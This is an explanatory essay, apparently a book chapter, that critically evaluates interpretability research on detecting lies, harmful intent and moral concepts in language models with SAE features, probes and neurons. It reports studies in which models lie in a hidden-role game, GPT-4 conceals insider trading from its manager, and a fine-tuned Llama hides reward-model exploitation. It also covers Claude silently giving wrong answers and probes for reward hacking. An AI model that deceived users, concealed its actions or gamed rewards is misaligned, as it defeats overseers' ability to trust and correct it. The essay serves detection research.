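Suppose someone runs 1,000 passages through a model, and 20 of them contain a lie. A "deception" feature fires on 50 passages, 5 of which are lies. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of lies that the feature catches:

precision = 5 / 50 = 10%

recall = 5 / 20 = 25%

Of the 50 passages on which the feature fires, only 5 contain lies, and it misses 15 of the 20 lies in the full set. It still beats chance, since 50 passages picked at random would contain one lie on average. Someone could post the five correct detections as convincing examples, and readers would not see the false alarms or the missed lies.

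Accuracy, the share of all passages classified correctly, is misleading when lies are rare. This feature classifies 940 of the 1,000 passages correctly, or 94%, but a feature that never fired would reach 98%.

A balanced test would make this feature look better than it is, just as balanced fuzzing tests do for labels. With 500 lies and 500 honest passages, its precision would be 84%.

These figures all change if a researcher counts only activations above some threshold. AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen lie activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen honest passage, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

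### A game that rewards lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested deception features on lies that the models themselves told. The four independent researchers had no computing budget and adapted the party game Secret Hitler. The five players are three Liberals, a Fascist and a Fascist Leader, who wins immediately if the others elect them president.

The model plays the Leader, with instructions to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. It reads a pre-written transcript of five rounds and joins in the sixth, when it is the candidate. Two players ask whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist, and one adds that silence will count as a confession. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but no one enforces them, and the new president can pardon offenders. The model lies if it claims to be a Liberal.

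DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 trials on each of 38 models, and every model lied at least once. Even a model that lied only 20% of the time would have an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten trials. They report that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied every time, and that Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with two lies in ten trials. But according to a caption in the paper, only two of the ten Grok trials remained after an account closed, so the 20% may partly reflect lost records.

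The lying didn't depend on the political theme. When snails and slugs replaced the Liberals and Fascists, all six models tested lied at least once. Models also lied in versions with neutral team names such as Pink and Turquoise.

### Four inactive features and one active one

To see whether Gemma's features responded to the lies, DeLeeuw and colleagues searched for labels about deception, dishonesty, manipulation and falsehood. They name five features:

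| Feature | Label | During the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | deception and betrayal | mostly inactive |
| 1741 | falsehoods in political speech | mostly inactive |
| 6442 | deception and manipulation | mostly inactive |
| 10248 | misinformation in news contexts | mostly inactive |
| 5665 | secrecy in interactions | reliably active |

The first four were also inactive on selected transcripts from an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader, used an insider tip and hid this from its manager.

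These results are hard to check because the appendix doesn't give the layer, so nobody can be sure which feature 14971 the researchers tested. The appendix identifies the dictionary only as "GemmaScope-res-16k" and adds that later tests used the version for the chat model. The paper elsewhere mentions "Gemma 2 8B", a size that does not exist, so the model was probably Gemma 2 9B.

The paper also doesn't report how strongly or how often each feature fired. The appendix describes features 14971, 1741 and 5665 as "consistently flagged". This may mean they kept appearing in label searches. If it means they activated consistently, it contradicts the main text.

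The four features' inactivity is not very surprising. In one lie, Gemma claimed to be a Liberal who shared the other players' commitment to open government. An honest Liberal could give the same speech, so a reader can spot the lie only by comparing the speech with the role assigned at the start of the game. A feature that fires on descriptions of deception, such as "she tricked him", would have nothing to respond to in the speech.

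The same ambiguity affects the one feature that fired. The game has hidden roles and secret loyalties, so a secrecy feature might fire whether or not the candidate lies. A simple control would be to make the model a Liberal and change as little else in the transcript as possible. The model would presumably give a similar speech, but a true one. If feature 5665 fired just as strongly, it would be useless for detecting lies in this game. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report such a test, so the feature's precision is unknown.

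The model was also bluffing in a game the user asked it to play, and some people wouldn't count that as lying because it deceives no one about the world outside the game. A feature for sincere deception could reasonably stay inactive. However, the labels don't distinguish sincere deception from bluffing, and a feature for "deception and betrayal" learned from general text should cover betrayals in fiction and games. The result is good evidence against using these labels to find lies. It is much weaker evidence that the model has no internal representation of lying, because the researchers name only five features from a dictionary of about 16,000.

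### Steering did not stop the lies

DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to make the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B tell the truth. They call its features "LlamaScope", but the SAE and labels came from Goodfire, not from the Llama Scope collection for Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE that Goodfire released for the 70B model reads layer 50.

The researchers used Goodfire's dashboard to set each feature between −1, which they describe as complete suppression, and +1, the maximum. They chose more than 100 features by hand, including ones for deception, dishonesty, scheming and identity, and used the version of the game with snails and slugs. Llama was the leader of the slugs but continued to claim "I am a Snail". It lied both when a feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 and when it was set to +1.

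Suppressing a feature for bananas stopped Llama from mentioning them, as expected. This shows that the dashboard could change Llama's output, but avoiding a topic is much easier than changing a decision. To tell the truth in the game, Llama had to disobey explicit instructions and give up its best chance of winning. A better comparison would be a feature that reliably changes another choice in the game, such as which player to nominate.

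The steering may also have failed because the Llama features were already inactive, like those in Gemma. If −1 switches a feature off, it has no effect on an inactive one. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report whether the Llama features were active during the lies.

Small effects would have been easy to miss. Llama 3.3 70B was among the models that lied in 90% to 100% of trials. If suppressing a feature had lowered the rate from 95% to 70%, a single attempt would still probably have produced a lie. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts per feature.

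The appendix lists three exceptions, apparently from the same steering experiments:

- Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie, but made the replies much less coherent.
- Turning up a feature for "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that resembled public apologies.
- Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts where it otherwise told the truth.

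The third exception suggests that at least one deception feature can affect lying, though only in the unwanted direction. The second is a reminder that a feature's label may be no guide to the effect of steering it. Neither result was compared with steering a random feature, and among more than 100 features, a few striking results are likely by chance.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also consider whether the incoherent replies could be a partial success. Llama may depend on the same features to lie and to follow the game, in which case no steering setting would remove only the lie. Steering with identity features often reduced the output to repetitions of "I am", which fits this idea but could also be ordinary damage from strong steering.

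### Insider trades and refusals

DeLeeuw and colleagues got more encouraging results from a second experiment, which did not use labels to choose features. They recombined wording from Scheurer's experiment into 149 prompts about insider trading and gave them to a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They classified a reply as "engagement" if the model executed the trade, "helpful" if it found the trade without executing it, and "refusal" otherwise, with most replies falling in the last group.

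For each feature, they then calculated the difference between its average activations in two groups:

difference = |average for engagement − average for refusal|

The researchers used Goodfire SAEs for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In two-dimensional plots that place similar activation patterns close together, engagement and refusal formed separate clusters for both models.

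The smaller model's top features are labeled "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", which suggests a simple explanation. A reply that executes a trade has to name a stock and a number of shares, probably in a fixed format, so features for trading and structured data would separate it from a refusal even if the trade were legal. If the activations came from the prompts instead, the prompts that led to trades may have been worded differently from those that led to refusals.

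Adding prompts in which the same trades are based on public information would help. If the features fired equally on the legal and illegal trades, they would be tracking trading rather than misconduct.

The experiment also doesn't measure lying. In Scheurer's original version, GPT-4 made the trade and then concealed the reason from its manager, but the categories in this experiment cover only the trade. DeLeeuw and colleagues show plots but don't report accuracy on new prompts. With about 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some features would differ between the groups by chance.

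### Concealment and confession

An independent researcher studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The researcher used a larger dataset of 3,573 pairs of replies, which gives clearer statistics. The two replies in each pair answered the same prompt, one concealing this objective and the other confessing it.

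The researcher ran each reply through the model, averaged the activations at layer 50 over all its tokens, and used an SAE to convert the average into 65,536 feature strengths. Testing this many features would normally produce thousands of false positives at the usual 5% level. The researcher therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests:

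0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 0.00000076

The researcher counted 43 features that were significantly more active in concealing replies at this level. The count may be slightly off, because one of the five listed examples has a p-value of 0.0000045, which does not meet the threshold, but chance can't explain most of the others.

These features are still poor detectors individually. With thousands of examples, even a tiny difference can be highly statistically significant. Feature 6725 has the smallest p-value listed, about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. If activations roughly followed bell curves, this p-value would mean that a concealing reply activates the feature more strongly than a confession about 58% of the time. For feature 53054, which has the largest average difference listed, the figure would be about 54%. These percentages are approximate because real activations are more skewed. The 43 features might do better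 together.

The features also seem to respond to evasive phrasing. Feature 6725 fires on boilerplate such as "As an AI language model", and feature 53054 fires on praise for the user's question. Chatbots use both kinds of phrasing even when they aren't being deceptive, so either feature would probably raise many false alarms in ordinary conversations.

A comparison with the original Llama, which had no training in concealment, supports this interpretation for some features. The original model already showed half the difference for feature 53054, and a larger difference than the trained model for feature 57634. But it showed almost no difference for feature 33404, so that feature may reflect something the deceptive training added.

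The difference was absent in two other checks, which are harder to interpret. The first included the whole conversation, and averaging over the prompt that each pair shared may have diluted the contrast. The second used a separate set of 57,000 examples about exploiting the reward model rather than hiding it. The second result suggests that the features don't respond to just any pair of good and bad replies, but they could still be responding to evasive wording.

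Llama didn't write these replies during the experiment. It processed them as finished text, without the questions that came before them. The results therefore concern how Llama represents evasive writing, and may not apply when a model conceals something in a reply it is writing.

### Harmful intent in disguise

Detecting a harmful request should be easier than detecting a lie, because the evidence is usually in the prompt. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives every number in the residual stream its own weight:

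score = w · x + b

Here x is the activations, and training on labeled prompts sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe amounts to a single direction, like a feature, but examples of the target concept determine where it points.

The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. To make the test harder, Smith and colleagues added jailbreaks to some harmful requests, for example asking the model to play a character in a coming-of-age show. They also made some dangerous-looking text harmless, for example by asking only how many words it contained. A feature that fired on the word "bomb" would wrongly flag a request to count the words in a question about bombs.

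The training set had 4,046 prompts and the validation set had 1,014. A third set of 3,850 prompts came from different collections and used disguises that did not appear in training, such as an "evil confidant" jailbreak and requests to repeat a text in capitals. The third set matters most because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.

The linear probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the new ones. The best single feature was much worse and could not properly separate even the training prompts. Smith and colleagues had used the correct answers to find this feature, so someone who picked one by searching the same dictionary for "harmful" could at best have matched it on the training prompts.

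Probes that combined about 5 to 20 features did better. They came close to the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompts but were noticeably worse than it on new kinds. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe with only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

The original Gemma Scope dictionaries may have been at a disadvantage because their training data did not include replies written by the chat model. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap between single features and the linear probe. Adding the harmful and harmless prompts to that training made no clear difference.

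Part of the problem is that the SAE loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's performance on new prompts fell by 0.048 with the original dictionary and by 0.039 after the extra training. On the training prompts it fell by only about 0.001, so the missing information mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

Another possible explanation is that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few ideas such as danger and violence, so even a perfect dictionary might need many features to represent it. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns just as well as it represents relevant ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes, but their results can't separate them.

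SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in an early version of the dataset. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to fire on question marks. This worked because the harmless prompts, taken from Alpaca, included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers corrected such differences before the final test. The correction probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

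Other comparisons gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on many datasets and found that simple methods could match them, including for spotting flawed data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of that work, describes the results as substantially more negative than the team's earlier ones. At Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had used each SAE feature's highest activation anywhere in a prompt to detect prompts about dangerous biology, and found a slight advantage for SAE features. Smith and colleagues tried the same approach on harmful intent and found only a small benefit. They also cite work by Apollo Research on deceptive behavior, in which linear probes again did better than SAE probes.

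Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority after these results. By December 2025, the team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on more practical problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

Trained probes can also detect misconduct by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn a reward, and probes that detect it in real time. A model's activations can therefore contain information about its own bad behavior even if a search for "cheating" or "deception" finds no feature that responds. However, training a probe requires labeled examples, which are straightforward to collect for harmful requests but difficult to collect for lies that no one has yet caught.

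### A refusal feature that changes answers

Harm features sometimes respond and influence what a model says. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, Claude answered only 62 correctly (48.1%).

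In many of these cases Claude gave a wrong answer to a question it could answer correctly, without openly refusing. Goel and colleagues traced the change to attention heads, which compare a "query" from one token with "keys" from earlier tokens to determine which tokens to take information from. Harm-detecting features on the key side interacted with refusal features on the query side, which reduced the attention to the correct answer.

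The researchers identified a single refusal feature as responsible on the query side. Steering against it raised accuracy to 93%, or about 120 correct answers. This result is much stronger evidence than a label, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict which feature to change and measured the effect over the whole dataset. It also suggests Claude still had the information it needed to answer correctly.

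The contrast with *The Secret Agenda* may come partly from how the researchers chose their features. Goel and colleagues looked for features involved in producing the wrong answers, while DeLeeuw and colleagues started with labels. The decisive feature in Claude concerned refusal, so a search for "deception" could have missed it. The situations also differed, since Claude was withholding information from someone with harmful plans, while the models in the game were trying to win. Goel and colleagues present their findings as preliminary, and outsiders can't run the model to check them, as with Claude 3 Sonnet.

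### Single neurons as harm detectors

A visitor to Neuronpedia who wants to detect harmful text usually has no labeled examples, so they can't train a probe. Their realistic alternatives are to search for keywords or to compare a text's meaning with a description of the harm. A feature is useful for detection only if it beats these methods, which need no access to the model's activations. *The Secret Agenda* and the concealment study don't compare features with these methods.

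Shone and Dunlap (2026) made this comparison with individual neurons in open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons are part of the model, so using them requires no SAE. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), argues that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

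To choose a neuron, they use a Claude agent or a simple similarity search that considers the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, an automated description, and a readout of what the neuron contributes to the model's output. This is more careful than a label search because it uses both when the neuron fires and what effect it has, so a neuron with a misleading description is more likely to be rejected.

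In most cases, the neurons that Shone and Dunlap chose beat both kinds of search at spotting harmful text, but classifiers trained on labeled examples usually did better still. This is the most favorable result so far for someone without training data, and visitors to Neuronpedia could try something similar with its catalogue of 8.6 million neurons. The neurons also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors in models that had received further training.

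Their detection result does not extend to lies. Harmful text usually contains some sign of the harm, such as instructions for making a weapon, and a neuron can respond to that sign directly. The lie "I am a Liberal" contains no such sign, so detecting lies with a chosen neuron would be difficult for the same reason it was with the deception features in the game.

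## Do moral features hold up when researchers choose and test them systematically?

Researchers can choose moral features without searching labels by writing many examples of a moral concept, computing a direction from them, and selecting the features whose directions are closest to it. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this for five moral concepts and then steered four models with the selected features. The models' answers to a moral questionnaire generally shifted as intended. But Yu and colleagues don't report steering with random features for comparison, and many of the features they found seem to be about illness, disasters or government rather than right and wrong.

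### Five foundations and a baseline

Moral Foundations Theory, from social psychology, holds that moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns. Yu and colleagues use five. Care is about cruelty and suffering, Fairness about cheating and exploitation, Loyalty about betraying one's group, Authority about defying legitimate leaders and traditions, and Sanctity about degradation and impurity. A rival theory reduces all moral judgment to perceived harm.

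The researchers started with a published set of one-sentence vignettes in which someone does something wrong. GPT-5 mini wrote more in the same style, and experts reviewed them, until each moral foundation had more than 200. One new vignette for Care describes a teenager laughing at a person who fumbles with their groceries. In a check, 39 participants rated the wrongness of the original vignettes at 3.45 out of 5 on average and the new ones at 3.31, a difference that was not statistically significant.

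Another 216 vignettes serve as the baseline and describe breaches of social convention, which might include wearing slippers to a wedding. Like the moral vignettes, they describe someone behaving badly in front of others, so subtracting them should remove whatever the model represents about odd behavior in general.

For each foundation and layer, Yu and colleagues recorded the residual stream h at the last token of every vignette and computed a concept vector:

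v = average h for the foundation − average h for the convention breaches

Suppose h held only two numbers, with an average of (4, 1) for the Care vignettes and (1, 5) for the convention breaches. The difference is (3, −4), which has a length of 5. Scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, −0.8).

The vector contains everything that differs between the two groups, including things unrelated to the foundation. Cruelty is usually more serious than bad manners, so all five vectors may partly represent seriousness. Yu and colleagues found that the moral vignettes are slightly longer on average (12.6 to 14.7 words, compared with 11.9). Using an automated measure, they found no consistent difference in emotional tone, so the vectors probably don't just represent negative language.

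### A test on Reddit posts

Vectors from one-sentence vignettes might not work on ordinary writing, so Yu and colleagues tested them on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral foundation. They kept only posts with a single, confident label and scored each one by the dot product v · h. A post about cruelty, for example, should score high on the Care vector.

The vectors distinguished labeled posts from baseline posts, but not very well. Across seven base models and five foundations, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen labeled post would outscore a random baseline post about 55% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures come from the best-performing layer for each combination of model and foundation, so they are somewhat higher than a layer chosen in advance would give.

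The result suggests that base models learn some moral distinctions from ordinary text. Chat training made the Care posts easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B, but made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The arrangement of the vectors didn't match Moral Foundations Theory, which groups Care with Fairness, and Loyalty with Authority and Sanctity. In most of the 14 models, Fairness, Loyalty and Authority were close together, while Care and Sanctity were each separate. Yu and colleagues suggest that training rewards compliance, which might draw those three together, and they caution against treating the result as evidence about human morality.

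### Choosing the ten closest features

To find features, Yu and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each concept vector and every decoder direction in the same layer's dictionary, then kept the ten closest. They used Llama Scope for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and dictionaries from Arditi's collection for the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used Qwen-Scope, a collection from the model's developer, for the base version of Qwen3 30B. They sampled every fourth layer.

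Unlike comparing contrasting pairs of sentences, this method doesn't measure when a feature fires, so it could select a feature that points in the Care direction but rarely fires on text about cruelty.

Every vector has ten closest features, even a meaningless one. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between a feature and a random direction has a standard deviation of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The ten closest of 131,072 features would typically be about four standard deviations above zero, a similarity of about 0.06, by chance.

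Yu and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline. In both versions of Llama, the selected features' similarity was well above the baseline at every sampled layer, peaking at layer 15 in the chat model and layer 19 in the base model. In the Qwen models, the similarity was much lower in the middle layers.

A random direction is an easy baseline to beat, because dictionaries contain directions that the model uses. A vector for the difference between cooking and gardening sentences would presumably beat it too. The comparison shows that the moral vectors and the dictionary represent something in common, but not that it is morality.

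### What the selected features respond to

Yu and colleagues labeled the features themselves instead of using Neuronpedia's labels. They ran 50,000 web documents through each model and collected the 40 that activated each feature most strongly. GPT-5.1 then read up to 64 tokens on either side of each activation peak. They told it to describe the pattern neutrally first and to name a moral foundation only if the evidence was strong.

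Three psychology experts and two computer science students checked every feature that GPT-5.1 had assigned to a moral foundation, and corrected about 8% of the interpretations. They could catch false moral labels but not moral features that GPT-5.1 had missed. They also knew which foundation GPT-5.1 had proposed, which may have made them more likely to agree.

The published tables have 68 entries:

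| Model | Care | Authority | Fairness | Sanctity | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 10 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 30B, base | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

No feature in the tables has a Loyalty label, although the researchers selected ten features for Loyalty at every sampled layer. In the first version of the paper, Yu and colleagues attributed this to the small number of web documents. That may be right, since betrayal is less common in web text than health advice. But the features closest to the Loyalty vector may instead have little to do with loyalty. The tables don't show which vector each feature was close to, so readers can't check how often a feature selected for one foundation received a label for another.

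Some of the features are convincing. One in Qwen 2.5 fires on text condemning bullying and coercion, and another on definitions of compassion. One in the chat version of Llama fires on passages about how people in authority should use their power.

Other features are moral only in a very loose sense. In the chat version of Llama, an Authority feature fires on mentions of assistants, including an assistant professor. A Fairness feature fires on discussions of the strength of evidence from medical studies. One of Qwen's Care features fires on descriptions of low-calorie food.

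A feature tied for the highest confidence, 0.93, is labeled "Graphic descriptions of extreme suffering and atrocity". Its example passage is about rabbits dying from a maggot infestation, which involves no wrongdoing. Several other Care features fire on diseases, injuries and natural disasters. These features may track suffering whatever its cause, in which case they would not distinguish a murder from a fatal illness.

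The tables also contain errors. Feature 44965 at layer 23 and feature 88535 at layer 27 appear in the tables for both the chat and base versions of Llama, with different labels and passages. The two versions have separate dictionaries, and the chance of two such matches between the tables is only about one in eight million, so a copying error or a mix-up between the dictionaries is much more likely than a coincidence. Yu and colleagues also cite feature 90260 at layer 19 as an example of emotional distress, but their table gives it an Authority label about organizational management.

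These problems make individual entries unreliable. They matter less for the steering results, because the features were selected using only the vectors, not the labels.

### Steering with ten features at once

Yu and colleagues steered each model along a concept vector, and separately along the decoder directions of the ten closest features. The steering strength ρ is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length at the steered layer. The main experiments used values of ρ up to 0.2.

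After each push, the model answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2, which asks people to rate statements about each foundation from 1 to 5. Instead of letting the model write an answer, the researchers calculated an average from its probabilities:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

They then fitted a straight line to the scores at different strengths. The slope measures how much a foundation's score rises as the push gets stronger.

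Yu and colleagues compared features with concept vectors across four models and five foundations, for a total of 20 combinations. The features had the larger effect in 17 of them. In a line of best fit across all 20, the features' slope rose by about 2.57 for each one-unit increase in the concept vector's slope.

This is surprising, because the features are only approximations to the vector. Averaging over many vignettes may blur together several mechanisms that the features separate. Yu and colleagues favor this explanation for Authority and Loyalty in the chat version of Llama, where the vectors had little effect and the features had more.

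A simpler possibility is that adding ten features makes a larger change than adding one vector. Ten perpendicular directions of equal length, added at the same strength, sum to a vector √10, or about 3.2, times as long as each one. If the directions partly align, the sum is longer still. Unless the researchers scaled the sum down to match the single vector, its size alone could account for a difference as large as the one they found.

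Two other results are consistent with this explanation. In the first version of the paper, which describes steering with one feature at a time, vectors usually had a larger effect than features in Qwen 2.5 7B. The slope for Care was 0.864 with the vector and 0.439 with a feature, and for Authority it was 0.522 and 0.144. In the later version, steering with features also reduced general ability more. At ρ = −0.2, the chat version of Llama lost 3.4 percentage points on MMLU with features and 0.6 with a vector, though this comparison is rough because the layers differed slightly.

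### The missing control

Yu and colleagues use a random baseline only for cosine similarity. They don't report steering with ten random features, or with ten features for an unrelated subject such as sports. This omission matters more than usual because of how they chose the layers.

For each foundation, the researchers used the layer with the steepest positive slope among those where the scores closely followed a straight line. Across all 14 models, the concept vectors met this standard in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. A random direction could also meet it, because a small push in almost any direction produces a nearly straight line, and a random direction would raise the score at about half the layers. If the effects at different layers were independent, it would have a 99% chance of raising the score at one or more of the seven sampled layers.

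The size of the effect is therefore better evidence than its direction. A vector or set of features for Care should raise the Care score much more than random ones do, even when researchers also choose the best layer for the random ones. It should also raise the Care score more than the Fairness or Authority score. Otherwise, it might just be making the model choose higher numbers, which would raise all five scores. Yu and colleagues correct for this tendency on another questionnaire, but the main scores are plain averages of the ratings.

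### From a questionnaire to conduct

A shift in a questionnaire score shows that steering changed how the model rates moral statements. This is more informative than a few striking replies because the researchers measured it the same way for every model, but the score can change even when the answer stays the same.

Suppose a model gives the ratings 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The score is 3.00. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.15, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.15, the score rises to 3.35, although the most likely answer is still 3. The effects in the study were often about this size or smaller. For the chat version of Llama, steering with concept vectors had a reported slope of 1.42, which is an increase of about 0.28 points at ρ = 0.2.

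Even if steering changes a model's answer, it might not change what the model does. A person can strongly agree that compassion matters and still ignore someone who needs help. Yu and colleagues cite Nunes and colleagues (2024), who found a similar gap in language models between the abstract principles they endorse and their judgments of concrete cases. A steered model might rate compassion more highly and still help a user write a cruel message to an ex-partner.

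Arditi and Chen's lost-wallet question comes closer to testing conduct because the model has to choose an action. An even better test would give the model a task in which it could cheat or hurt someone, and count how often it does. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not comprehensively measure side effects on refusals, bias or toxic language.

The researchers tested whether steering affected answers about other values, but they used a vector that runs from Authority toward Care, not the features. According to earlier research on people, pushing a model toward Care should increase its support for values such as benevolence and reduce its support for tradition and conformity. The values moved in the expected direction in 64 of 84 cases (76%). Two of the six measures are combinations of others, so the cases overlap and the evidence is weaker than it would be from 84 independent cases.

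The same push should have made the models describe themselves as more liberal, but only four of the 14 did. Another four showed no measurable change, and six described themselves as more conservative. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is a noisy measure and that chat training discourages models from stating political views. Chat training can't explain the failures in base models, however. In the main text, the researchers still describe the shifts in both values and political ideology as matching the theory.

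The chat version of Qwen3 30B may not have been a fair test. It scored 26.45% on MMLU before any steering, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the base version scored 76.25%. The chat model is surely more capable than that, so reading answers directly from its probabilities probably doesn't work. This model also accounts for both combinations in which the concept vectors failed the straight-line standard.

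### Would a label search have found them?

Yu and colleagues don't compare their labels with Neuronpedia's, so it is unknown how many of their features have a moral label on the site. The moral labels that are easy to find there belong to other features. For example, Neuronpedia labels feature 127109 at layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B "concepts related to ethics and moral values", the same label it gives feature 3614 in Gemma 2 2B. The study did not sample layer 17. It also skipped layer 20, which contains the "moral and ethical dilemmas" feature (11388), and layer 22, which contains the possible "Kant" feature (5494).

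Two other features come from layers that the study did sample. At layer 15 of Llama Scope, Neuronpedia labels feature 27088 "phrases emphasizing the protection and well-being of children and families". In Arditi's dictionary for layer 19 of the chat model, Neuronpedia labels feature 87510 "atrocity". Both labels fit Care well, but neither feature is in the study's tables. The features may not have been among the ten closest to any of the vectors, or GPT-5.1 may not have matched their passages to a moral foundation.

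The study's labels give some idea of what a search would miss. Only four of the 68 labels contain "moral" or a related form, seven contain "harm" or a related form, and none contains "ethics" or "ethical". Neuronpedia searches by meaning, so a search for "morality" might still find a label about atrocities or compassion, though probably ranked below the many labels that mention morality directly. It would be much less likely to find labels about organizational charts, flood compensation or early childhood development.

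A label search would miss something useful if steering with a feature for organizational charts changes a model's moral choices. But the study steered with ten features at a time, so it doesn't show which of them produced the effect, and the organizational features may have contributed nothing.

The missing comparison would be easy to make for the 17 entries from the base version of Llama, because Neuronpedia hosts the large Llama Scope dictionaries. Anyone could open the page for feature 18957 at layer 15, which Yu and colleagues labeled "Christian children's religious and moral education", and check whether Neuronpedia's label matches. Neuronpedia also hosts dictionaries from the collection they used for the chat version, but the feature numbers will correspond only if both sets of dictionaries come from the same training run.

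### Fifty-four prompts and the words in them

Researchers can also look for moral processing by giving a model moral problems and seeing which of its components respond. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this with 54 prompts in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*. They used a platform from the research organization Transluce that ranks a model's most active neurons and shows a machine-written description of each. The platform describes individual neurons rather than SAE features, but its descriptions serve a similar purpose to Neuronpedia's labels.

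The prompts came in four groups:

- 17 classic dilemmas, policy questions and questions about the nature of ethics.
- 6 role-playing scenarios.
- 15 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people at the cost of one, with different mechanisms for diverting the trolley.
- 16 versions of the trolley problem with different kinds of people on the tracks.

Dasdan and colleagues used a fixed set of rules to decide which neuron descriptions counted as ethical. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions that counted, with similar shares in all four groups, but their positions in the ranking differed much more. The first ethical neuron typically appeared in third place for the trolley problems and ninth place for the other prompts. If 5% were ethical and the order were random, it would typically appear in about 13th or 14th place.

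The philosophical questions presumably contain more explicit talk about ethics than the trolley problems do, so ethical neurons should rank higher on them if they respond only to moral words. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that the neurons may rank higher on the trolley problems because those involve a concrete choice about harming identifiable people. But all 31 trolley prompts are versions of one problem, so a few neurons that respond specifically to trolley problems could produce the same pattern.

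The descriptions of the other neurons near the top often reflected the setting of the prompt rather than its moral content. For example, when the mechanism for diverting the trolley varied, some of the highest-ranked neurons had descriptions related to that mechanism. The titles that Transluce's software gave to groups of neurons followed the same pattern.

Dasdan and colleagues propose that the wording of a prompt might determine which family of neurons dominates, and that the model then answers within that frame. If so, changing an irrelevant detail could change the moral verdict. The activations alone are weak evidence for this proposal, because any model has to process the words it reads. A neuron for levers should fire when a prompt mentions a lever, even if the verdict depends entirely on the number of people at risk.

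The verdicts are also inconclusive. Llama recommended diverting the trolley in 19 of the 31 versions, recommended against it in one, and gave no clear recommendation in 11. The researchers kept only one response to each prompt, and the model's settings allowed some randomness, so repeating the same prompt might have produced as much variation as changing the mechanism or the people. They also found no difference between the two trolley groups in how highly the ethical neurons ranked, but with only 15 and 16 prompts in the groups, they could easily have missed a small difference.

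Dasdan and colleagues call the study exploratory and make no causal claims. They did not check the neuron descriptions against these prompts or change any activations. They also point out that a model could carry out moral reasoning through neurons whose descriptions never mention it, so a small share of neurons with ethical descriptions doesn't mean that ethics has a small role in the answer. Few of the feature labels in Yu and colleagues' tables mention morality, which makes this possibility more plausible.

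Researchers could test the framing idea directly by suppressing the neurons for the lever while leaving the moral problem unchanged, then comparing the verdicts over many responses. As a control, they could suppress an equal number of equally active neurons for some other detail. According to Dasdan and colleagues, Liga and Yu have already run broadly similar causal tests on neurons in Llama 3 8B, steering the model's normative stance and using neutral prompts to check whether the effect was specific to moral questions.

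## When a labelled feature fails, is the label or the feature at fault?

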